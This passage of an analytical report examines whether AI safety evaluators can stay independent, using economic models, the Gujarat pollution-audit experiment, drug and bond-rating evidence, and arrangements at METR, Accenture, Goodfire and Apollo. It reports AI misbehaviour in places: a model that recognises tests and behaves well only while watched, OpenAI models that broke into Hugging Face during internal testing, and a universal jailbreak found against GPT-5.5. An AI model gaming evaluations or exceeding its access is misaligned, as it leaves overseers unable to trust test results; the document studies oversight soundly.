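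*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who runs tests and then decides which results to disclose. In its model, readers can take this selection into account, and the sender may do no worse than if it had promised to disclose everything. But readers must respond to non-disclosure in the way the sender likes least, to keep it from deviating. AI companies rarely face that response, because customers and officials who have never seen an outside review of a product tend to treat the lack of one as normal. The White House accord could change this slightly by leading readers to expect a result from its signatories, but the reports go to a board committee, so the public may still see nothing.

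### When a false endorsement pays

The share s in the formula depends on how many evaluators would gain by giving way. An evaluator with an adverse finding, who cares about her own interests as well as the truth, will endorse falsely if

B + H > pL + c

Here B is the business she would lose by publishing the finding, and H is the harm the company threatens, reduced if she doubts the company would carry out the threat. On the other side, p is the chance that someone exposes the false endorsement, L is the reputational and legal loss if they do, and c is how much lying itself bothers her.

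Suppose an auditor would lose a $300,000 contract and spend $200,000 defending a threatened lawsuit if she published an adverse finding. She thinks a false endorsement would have a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost her $3 million. She would also need $100,000 to make up for lying. Endorsing saves her $500,000 at an expected cost of $400,000, so she endorses. If the chance of exposure were 15%, the expected cost would be $550,000 and she would publish the adverse finding.

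For many AI safety claims, p may be very small. When a bond defaults, whoever rated it highly is embarrassed, but a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "acceptably low" could be false for years without a catastrophe. Exposure is more likely to come from a leak, or from another team that breaks the same safeguards. The evaluator can also lower both p and c by softening her wording instead of lying outright, since a milder phrase is hard to prove wrong. A fairly small contract might then be enough to sway her.

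Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) reach a similar conclusion about bond-rating agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, agencies inflate ratings more when they expect it to do less damage to their reputation, or when more investors take ratings at face value.

Payments and threats are on the same side of the inequality, but they don't cost the company the same, because it has to pay a bribe that works and may never have to carry out a threat that works. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models pressure groups that use both on public officials, and it counts lawsuits and smear campaigns as threats along with violence. Its most extreme example is a Colombian guerrilla group that told 463 mayors to resign in 2002. Within two months, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

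In their model, threats also affect who takes the job. Able people compare a public post with what they could earn privately, and threats make the post less attractive, so the best candidates stay away. People who could evaluate AI systems can usually earn more by building them. If threats drive away the best of them, those who remain will endorse more unsafe systems by mistake, and the 20% in the example will rise even when nobody is applying pressure.

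Readers' reactions also affect the inequality. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* considers an authority that relies on a monitor's reports about someone who can retaliate against the monitor if the authority acts on them. An authority that responds too readily can end up with no reports, because its interventions help the wrongdoer decide whom to threaten. An AI evaluator who publishes under her own name is even easier to target. If regulators halted a release after every adverse finding, each finding would be more useful to the public, but the company would also have more reason to prevent it.

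### When the evaluator sides with the company

The inequality leaves out whoever relies on the evaluator's report. The economist Jean Tirole includes that party in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), as a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer samples the parts and tells the owner how many are bad, and the owner can't check.

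If the owner can see every payment, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report contains, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do best by reporting few faults and sharing what the worker gains. In this example the owner learns nothing at any price and wouldn't hire the engineer, whom Tirole calls "completely useless".

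This is the last row of the table, with the public as owner, the evaluator as engineer and the developer as worker. Tirole didn't think supervision always fails this badly. If the owner can later observe something related to the quality of the parts, the engineer's pay can depend on it, and the engineer becomes useful again. Serious incidents might provide that evidence for AI, though they arrive late and many unsafe systems may never cause one.

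Tirole also assumed that the principal chooses and pays the supervisor, so in his model only the secret payments are a problem. In AI, the developer often chooses and pays the evaluator openly. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the audited organisation pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. The public has no contract with these evaluators, so it can't offer them Tirole's fixed wage.

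His account of hidden rewards fits AI better. He expected most of these rewards to involve no money and thought long relationships made them easier to sustain. He cited the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told managers little. An embedded evaluator could likewise come to side with the people being evaluated and report little about them.

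### Shopping among honest raters

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that the published record can be biased even if every evaluator is honest. The seller of an asset collects several ratings and discloses the best. Each agency's rating is right on average, but investors don't allow for the ratings they never see. This makes little difference for simple assets, because the agencies nearly agree, but ratings of complex assets vary more, and the best one can be far too high. More agencies make the problem worse because the seller has more ratings to choose from.

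In the example with three evaluators, an investor of this kind would read the one published endorsement and put the probability at 0.92, when only 0.83 is justified. A reader who knew about the other two reports would not make this mistake. The harm therefore depends partly on how naive readers are, and the model assumes their naivety without explaining it.

AI systems are complex enough for developers to shop for favourable evaluations. But bond issuers can choose among several established agencies that grade on similar scales, while AI evaluators are few and specialised. A developer therefore has less choice of evaluator but more control over what each one examines. It could ask one group about biology and another about hacking, give each a different version of the model, and publicise the most favourable report. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that would stop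 companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

### Choosing the test

A company can also gain when its audience knows everything about the test and reasons perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full result.

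If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones, which adds another 30 people. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, sees that each incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and convicts all 60. Kamenica (2019) classes this as persuasion, not as an incentive.

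The same thing could happen with an AI regulator who allows a release only if the probability that the system is safe is at least 0.90. If the prior probability is 0.70, a perfect test would lead the regulator to allow 70% of releases. The developer could instead choose a test that passes every safe system and about 26% of unsafe ones, perhaps by limiting the time for attacks or leaving out some kinds of misuse. A pass would then raise the probability of safety to exactly 0.90, and the regulator would allow nearly 78% of releases. Because this test never fails a safe system, any failure would prove that the system is unsafe.

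Pressure on the evaluator can backfire against this regulator. An unpressured evaluator's endorsement is worth 0.92, which meets the regulator's threshold. Once the regulator believes that pressure has turned more than about 6% of adverse findings into endorsements, no endorsement meets the threshold, and the developer loses approvals it would have won without the pressure. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender communicating with a rational audience can do no better than to choose the test and report the result honestly. A company that pressures evaluators is therefore mostly relying on its readers to underestimate the pressure.

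Their model assumes that both sides start with the same information, that the audience sees how the test works, and that the sender cannot hide or distort the result. They defend the last assumption with cases such as clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone if they want to publish in a major medical journal. Frontier AI testing often meets none of these conditions. Developers have usually run their own tests first, so they may already know which questions to avoid, and a system card may not make the method clear.

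Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, relax the assumption about hiding results. Their sender commits to one public test and can then privately run more and disclose only some of them. If the audience is unsure enough about how many more tests the sender could run, and the sender would gain by choosing which to disclose, the sender does worse than if it could commit to hiding nothing. An honest developer's audience has the same doubt, so the developer might gain by letting an outsider log every test it runs.

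None of these models covers a system that works against the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to deploy another. If the AI can tell the two situations apart, it behaves well in the test and misbehaves once deployed. If it can't, and the evaluator deploys after any good result, it does best by misbehaving at random half the time, which gives it a 1/4 chance of passing the test and then misbehaving in deployment.

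If the evaluator is under no pressure, but half of the unsafe systems that would have failed her tests recognise the tests and behave safely, she endorses 60% of unsafe systems and still 95% of safe ones. A system she endorses then has a 0.79 chance of being safe, the same as when pressure turned half her adverse findings into endorsements. Her adverse findings also become weaker evidence. A system that receives one has a 0.23 chance of being safe, up from 0.13, because she catches fewer unsafe systems and raises just as many false alarms.

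## Who pays evaluators and what payment does to their findings

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as AI companies often do with their evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for a random half of the factories in the study. Most research on paid evaluators compares cases where the payer wasn't randomly assigned, so it's hard to tell whether the money caused the difference in findings. The Gujarat experiment avoids that problem, though it changed several things at once.

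### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state's High Court created the audit system in 1996. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sample its waste water and chimney gases, and send their report to the plant and to the regulator. Formal safeguards require every audit team to include people with the relevant degrees and to renew its certificate every two years, bar firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allow the regulator to strike off an auditor who files false reports. The regulator also punishes polluters, and about one plant in ten had its utilities disconnected in the year before the experiment.

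Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Most of the plants were textile factories, where a proper audit would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported.

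The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, the researchers and the regulator made four changes.

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
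- In the second year, they tied the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both arrangements.

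At the plants that hired their own auditors, 93% of the auditors' readings for particles in chimney smoke were within the legal limit, and 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Of the colleges' readings, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. If the plants had adjusted their equipment to stay just inside the law, the colleges' readings should have clustered there too. The auditors appear to have made up numbers that showed compliance without attracting attention.

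The table covers all the pollutants. The first two rows come from estimates by Duflo and colleagues. The other rows follow from those two if auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings actually within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations reported as within the limit | 65% | 14% |
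| Likelihood ratio of "within the limit" | 1.5 | 7 |
| Chance that "within the limit" is true | 66% | 92% |

The regulator therefore learned very little from an ordinary audit. Someone who guessed, without seeing the report, that a reading was within the limit would have been right 56% of the time. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 is close to the 1.6 in the invented example where pressure turned half of an evaluator's adverse findings into endorsements.

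The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors at reformed plants still put 39% of their smoke readings in the suspicious band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit at all. Duflo and colleagues suspect that, among plants hiring their own auditors, especially dirty ones were more likely not to file.

Plants also polluted less when their auditors became more truthful. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty, since the regulator threatened closure or cut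 off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect is less certain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to about 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the reform worked

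The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Every reformed plant got the random assignment, the central payment and the repeat checks together, and there were too few plants to test each change separately.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at a plant that had hired it. So the reform didn't work just by replacing dishonest firms with honest ones, or by making auditors richer and therefore more scrupulous everywhere.

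The evidence on the individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, although it was not randomly assigned. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they now thought they could be checked there too.

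Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the readings. If auditors were paid centrally but not assigned at random, plants could still choose a lenient one. If repeat checks were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because it would get them hired again.

If they are right, changing only who pays for AI evaluations would do much less than the full Gujarat reform did. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which also applies to evaluators who refuse the companies' money. Repeat checks would also be harder in AI. Anyone can take a second sample from a drain, but a second team of evaluators would need the same version of the model and similar access.

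The experiment lasted only two years, and the people doing the checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Company money in drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), an updated review for the medical-evidence network Cochrane, covered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. It found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked well. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported this, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

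Six of the papers checked whether studies' conclusions matched the studies' results. They matched 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. A researcher can therefore report every number correctly and still favor the sponsor in the conclusion. An AI evaluator can do the same by softening how she describes her findings.

Standard checks of a trial's quality didn't explain the difference in outcomes. These checks cover things like whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly, and a trial can pass them even if its research question was chosen to suit the sponsor. A company might compare its drug with a weak competitor, or with too low a dose of a good one. According to the reviewers, the ways a sponsor can influence a study include how researchers frame the question, analyse the data and select results for publication (Medical Xpress, 2017). One of the reviewers,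 Lisa Bero, complained that no standard tool for assessing bias counted industry sponsorship as a risk.

But companies also choose which drugs to test. They may pay mainly for trials they have good reason to think will succeed, while public funders take on more doubtful treatments. Sponsored trials would then get better results even if no researcher favoured a sponsor. The review doesn't show how much of the 1.27 comes from this. The choice of drugs is a weaker explanation for the mismatch between results and conclusions, because a better drug should improve both.

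### Bond ratings before and after borrowers paid

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They used to charge investors for the grades, but in the 1970s they began charging the borrowers who issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for a few years borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other to rate the same bonds.

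*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging borrowers. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. When S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the borrower, on bonds likely to bring in larger fees and bonds of lower credit quality.

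Because the grades compared are for the same bonds, a change in the economy is unlikely to have caused the rise. S&P may have been too cautious before 1974, in which case its higher grades might have been more accurate. The link with fees makes this explanation less convincing, since larger fees shouldn't make a bond safer.

Later studies of credit rating agencies found something similar. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings from an agency paid by borrowers with those from an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored complex debt products after their release judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that had rated them.

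### Does a paid evaluator believe the report?

An auditor in Gujarat who reported a sample that nobody had taken must have known the number was false. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman studied a less obvious bias in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). They gave people the same information about a company for sale and asked what it was worth. Some participants acted as auditors for the buyer and others for the seller. The seller's auditors publicly reported higher values than the buyer's.

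The researchers also asked for private estimates and rewarded people for accuracy, so participants who had only been pleasing their clients could now earn more by giving their real opinion. Their private estimates still leaned the same way as their public ones. They seem to have believed what they reported and were not just trying to please their clients.

If a paid evaluator already thought she was being accurate, a confidential interview would reveal little about her, and a bonus for accuracy might not help much either.

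The Gujarat results look more hopeful. Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment partly as a test of earlier work by Bazerman and others, which suggested that auditors deeply involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat audit firms reported much more accurately at the reformed plants, so their bias can't have been a fixed habit. But under the reform, plants could no longer choose and pay their auditors, so the results don't show that the firms could have stayed impartial while working for the plants.

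The two tasks also differed in how much room they left for interpretation, since the value of a company is much more a matter of opinion than the amount of ammonia in a water sample. AI evaluators do both kinds of work when they count how many attacks got past a safeguard and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptably low. Payment could bias their judgement even if they count honestly. Still, the participants were playing a role in a short experiment, and professional evaluators may have stronger habits and more to lose.

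### What keeps paid auditors honest

Defenders of paid auditing can argue that clients are paying for an auditor's reputation. A company gains little from an endorsement nobody believes, so an auditor known for leniency should lose customers. Duflo and colleagues partly agree. They think auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few large firms, and in a separate study they found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy brought higher fees even in Gujarat. But they note that in the United States, reporting had not stayed reliable without oversight even in very concentrated markets.

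Liability may also help auditors resist pressure from clients. Since 2002, US law has put the auditors of public companies under a separate board that can investigate and fine them. An auditor who expects an investigation has a reason to refuse a client, and can give the client that reason.

Professional standards alone did little in Gujarat. The auditors there had the right degrees and certificates and could not audit the same plant for more than three years. They could lose their licences for filing false reports, but the regulator hardly looked at the reports because it assumed they were wrong. The reputation and liability arguments have the same weakness, because both depend on someone finding the errors.

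That is a particular problem in AI, where few people can repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model. Evaluators are also harder to discipline because there are fewer standards to enforce. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture in September 2026, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### METR's free tokens

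METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies. When OpenAI asked it to help explain how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, METR did the work without payment, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It also planned to use its own money for its embedded work at Anthropic. Because developers don't pay METR, they can't withhold payment over an adverse finding.

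The free use of models is harder to classify. Evaluators need some of it to run their tests, but METR says that it also uses free tokens for research and engineering. It would otherwise have to buy that computing or do without it, so the companies are in effect subsidising some of its other work. "No payment" is therefore an incomplete description of the relationship, even before counting the power that companies have because they control access. The subsidy doesn't show that METR has softened a finding.

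### Accenture's two jobs

Accenture has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture offers clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and has launched a cybersecurity product with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture was already the largest user of the programming tool Claude Code.

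Anthropic is paying Accenture to look for faults in a product that Accenture also sells. The Gujarat auditors could lose only a client by reporting a violation. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was dangerous, the firm could lose Anthropic's fee and also have trouble selling Claude to its other clients. It would still have trouble selling Claude if a government paid for the evaluations instead.

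Accenture could afford to lose its contract with Anthropic more easily than a small firm whose largest customer was Anthropic. Its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even if it received all of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity, that would be about 0.3% of the total. It also has a reputation with thousands of other clients to protect. Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. But the managers who run the partnership may care more about their own unit's income than about the whole firm's, and the people doing the evaluations work for Faculty, a much smaller part of the company.

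Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. In saying so, Anthropic admitted that the arrangement isn't ideal, but it addressed only the fee. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict with their other business. When NPR asked Accenture about this, Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

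On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, under these conditions, evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, and their pay should not depend on their findings. Nothing public suggests that Accenture's pay depends on its findings, but it's hard to see how the firm could meet the condition about other business.

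### Goodfire and the growth of commercial evaluators

Goodfire is a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI later brought it in as an outside assessor, so one of Goodfire's shareholders competes with the company Goodfire is assessing. A harsh report could help Anthropic, while a lenient one could help Goodfire win more work from OpenAI. Goodfire might ignore both incentives, but a reader who knows about only one could misjudge the direction of any bias.

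Anthropic's requirement that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate doesn't cover an AI company holding equity in its evaluator. The researchers' letter comes closer, saying that frontier companies should not own or govern evaluators, but a small investment may not count as owning or governing.

As more commercial evaluators appear, it will matter who pays them. A firm that sells test results to banks choosing an AI model is paid like the old rating agencies, and its customers want to know about faults before they buy. A firm that bills the developer for each evaluation is paid like the agencies after the 1970s. Many firms may do both, and the larger customer is then likely to matter more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an auditor's worry about giving an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman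 of Fathom expects that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the large companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping".

Investors can add to the pressure. A start-up that has just raised $40 million, as Vals AI has, needs to grow, and a few AI companies are among the richest customers it could find. But the money could also let it turn down a contract with bad terms. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how soon the start-up needs to show a profit.

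### Donors who fear catastrophe

Donations could create the opposite bias. People who donate to AI safety groups often fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so they may be more willing to keep funding an evaluator that finds danger than one that keeps reporting no problems. Even if no donor asks for alarming results, evaluators might notice which reports impress donors, and people who share the donors' fears may be more likely to apply for the job.

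Such donors also have a reason to prefer a false alarm to a false endorsement, because they think a false endorsement could be disastrous. That preference could be sensible when deciding when to delay a model. It would still be a problem if the evaluator also adjusted the evidence toward alarm, because readers would then count the same caution twice.

Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better tests of AI capabilities because it doubted that existing ones were good enough for governments to rely on. Its stated aims don't mention alarming results, but its interest in dangerous capabilities could affect which questions evaluators ask. If donors fund ten studies of whether AI can help build a weapon and none of whether it can improve existing defences, the published evidence will look worrying even if all ten are accurate. Sponsors of drug trials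 can influence the evidence in the same way.

Mistaken adverse findings may be less likely to last than mistaken endorsements, because a developer that thinks a finding is wrong has the model, the data and a strong motive to show it. Nobody with that much information has a similar motive to correct an evaluator's mistaken endorsement. The developer's reply helps only if it publishes enough for others to judge it.

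David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has criticised METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, AFP reported. Its rules also forbid donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. That answers a charge that Anthropic or its staff pay METR. It doesn't address ties to investors, who may be neither executives nor employees, or ties through past jobs and friendships. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reported that METR's members include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

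The writer Kevin Bass claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz said the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. METR's published list of supporters includes neither organisation, although the list is incomplete.

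Moskovitz's answer rules out a personal profit, but a foundation can still care about the value of its shares because it can give away more when they rise. Forbes estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If the stake is that large, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the foundation about $77 million, slightly more than METR raised in six months. The foundation would therefore have a reason to want good news about Anthropic. Its stake would give METR the same reason only if METR receives the foundation's money and expects the foundation to react to a bad report, and neither is established.

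Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader argument about the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind the researchers' letter. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that pay for evaluators, and staff who move between all of them. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at the charitable funder Longview Philanthropy and then co-founded the evaluator Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if charities and evaluators had similar connections to BP and Shell.

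He then applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in an assessment after reading full details of the staff's conflicts. He expects people to reply that the billionaires have given their shares to charity or that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to see the evaluators as independent.

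Bak-Coleman makes a good case that these groups lack independence in appearance. But he doesn't identify a case where any of the connections changed a finding, and a shared donor is a much weaker tie than a client who can refuse to renew a contract. METR lists many kinds of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Losing one of them might matter less to METR than losing a major client would to a small commercial firm. But if most of its donors shared the same fears about AI, having many donors would not remove that source of bias.

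The critics also suspect METR of two different biases. Donors' fears would lead it to exaggerate the danger of AI in general, while ties to Anthropic's investors would lead it to go easy on Anthropic. Bass alleged a version of both. Either bias might show up if evaluators with different funders tested the same models, as Moody's and S&P once rated the same bonds. If METR were harsher than the others on every company, its donors' fears might be the reason, whereas the investors would be a more likely explanation for leniency towards Anthropic alone.

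## Control over access, time and publication

An evaluator with secure funding still can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. Even if METR spent all of its $71 million on researchers and computers, it would still depend on a few companies for the models it studies. Auditors in other fields usually depend less on any one company. A rating agency that loses one borrower, for example, has many others to rate.

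Anyone can pay to use an AI model once it is on sale, but customers can't see its behavior during training, its full written reasoning, or the incidents it caused inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so no customer could have found the problem first.

Because a developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, it can put pressure on the evaluator without paying it or threatening to sue. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators have very privileged access and "they know that it comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

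METR's early history shows how easily access can lapse. It tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, then seems to have had no special access for some time. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* adds that many people in AI safety wrongly believed METR had a standing arrangement with the companies. The lapse need not have been a punishment, since the companies had no duty to invite METR and could stop without a reason.

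### Invitation and scope

A developer chooses which evaluators to invite, and sometimes which of their staff may take part. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve the nonprofit's embedded staff and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible before showing somebody an unreleased model, but an evaluator that wants to avoid a refusal might not propose its most outspoken researcher, and nobody outside would know.

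Developers also worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to a rival. The Indian Express reported that one measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also make the evaluator depend on a single developer and prevent any one team from comparing two companies. Another proposal would have company employees watch the embedded teams at work.

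The next form of control is scope, meaning the questions the evaluator may ask and the material it may use to answer them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and that the field has no common way to describe levels of access. A company can therefore promise "deep access" and settle the details later.

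OpenAI's agreement with METR shows how much those details matter. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, and it had asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI agreed to a first assessment of a single training run, its largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results. METR can decide what to look for within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, Mother Jones reported.

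If METR finds nothing wrong in that run, its report could be accurate and readers could still learn little about the other runs. The developer in the regulator example created a similar problem by choosing a lenient test, but here readers can at least see the restriction. A narrow scope can also have an honest explanation, because METR is small and a team may learn more by examining one run thoroughly than by skimming ten.

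The newsletter thezvi found that none of OpenAI's four embedded assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was one of the main jobs Amodei had proposed for embedded evaluators.

### How much time the evaluator gets

SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20. SecureBio says it follows principles that expand on AEF-1 in every assessment. Following the standard allowed SecureBio to tell readers about the short access period, but didn't give it the power to make OpenAI wait.

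A rough calculation suggests how much less evidence a short test provides. If an unsafe model has one dangerous flaw, and evaluators have a 10% chance (an invented figure) of finding it on each day of testing, they would find it 88% of the time in 20 days but only 34% of the time in four. If they endorse any model in which they find nothing, and never raise a false alarm, an endorsement after 20 days raises a reader's probability that the model is safe from 0.70 to 0.95. An endorsement after four days raises it only to 0.78, about the same as when pressure turned half of an evaluator's adverse findings into endorsements.

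This assumes that every day is equally productive, which may be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute also needed time at the end to check the fix that OpenAI said it had made, but it couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix, but the public learned of that result only through OpenAI.

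METR and Redwood Research had a better experience when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They told OpenAI about gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they would have drawn their conclusions from a less complete record. OpenAI deserves some credit for extending it.

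Six days was still short for the amount of material. Mother Jones reported that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". METR later worked with internal data from Anthropic for about 11 weeks.

A tight deadline weakens an evaluator's endorsement just as much when the developer is responding to a competitor's upcoming release as when it is trying to influence the result. Delaying publication after the work is finished can also matter, because an adverse finding is less useful once millions of people are using the model. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication, Reuters reported.

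### Whom evaluators may talk to

Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's embedded team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees without that approval therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence.

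Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a safety test, Apollo could look for the test's results in the records it has permission to see. If it found nothing, it would have to ask OpenAI for formal confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account.

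The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken about work they weren't involved in, and an attestation gives the public a statement it can hold the company to. But the rule also lets OpenAI influence which testimony readers see, and an engineer who knows the company will hear her account may never give it. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before, citing its rules on sensitive information, so even approved employees may have been cautious.

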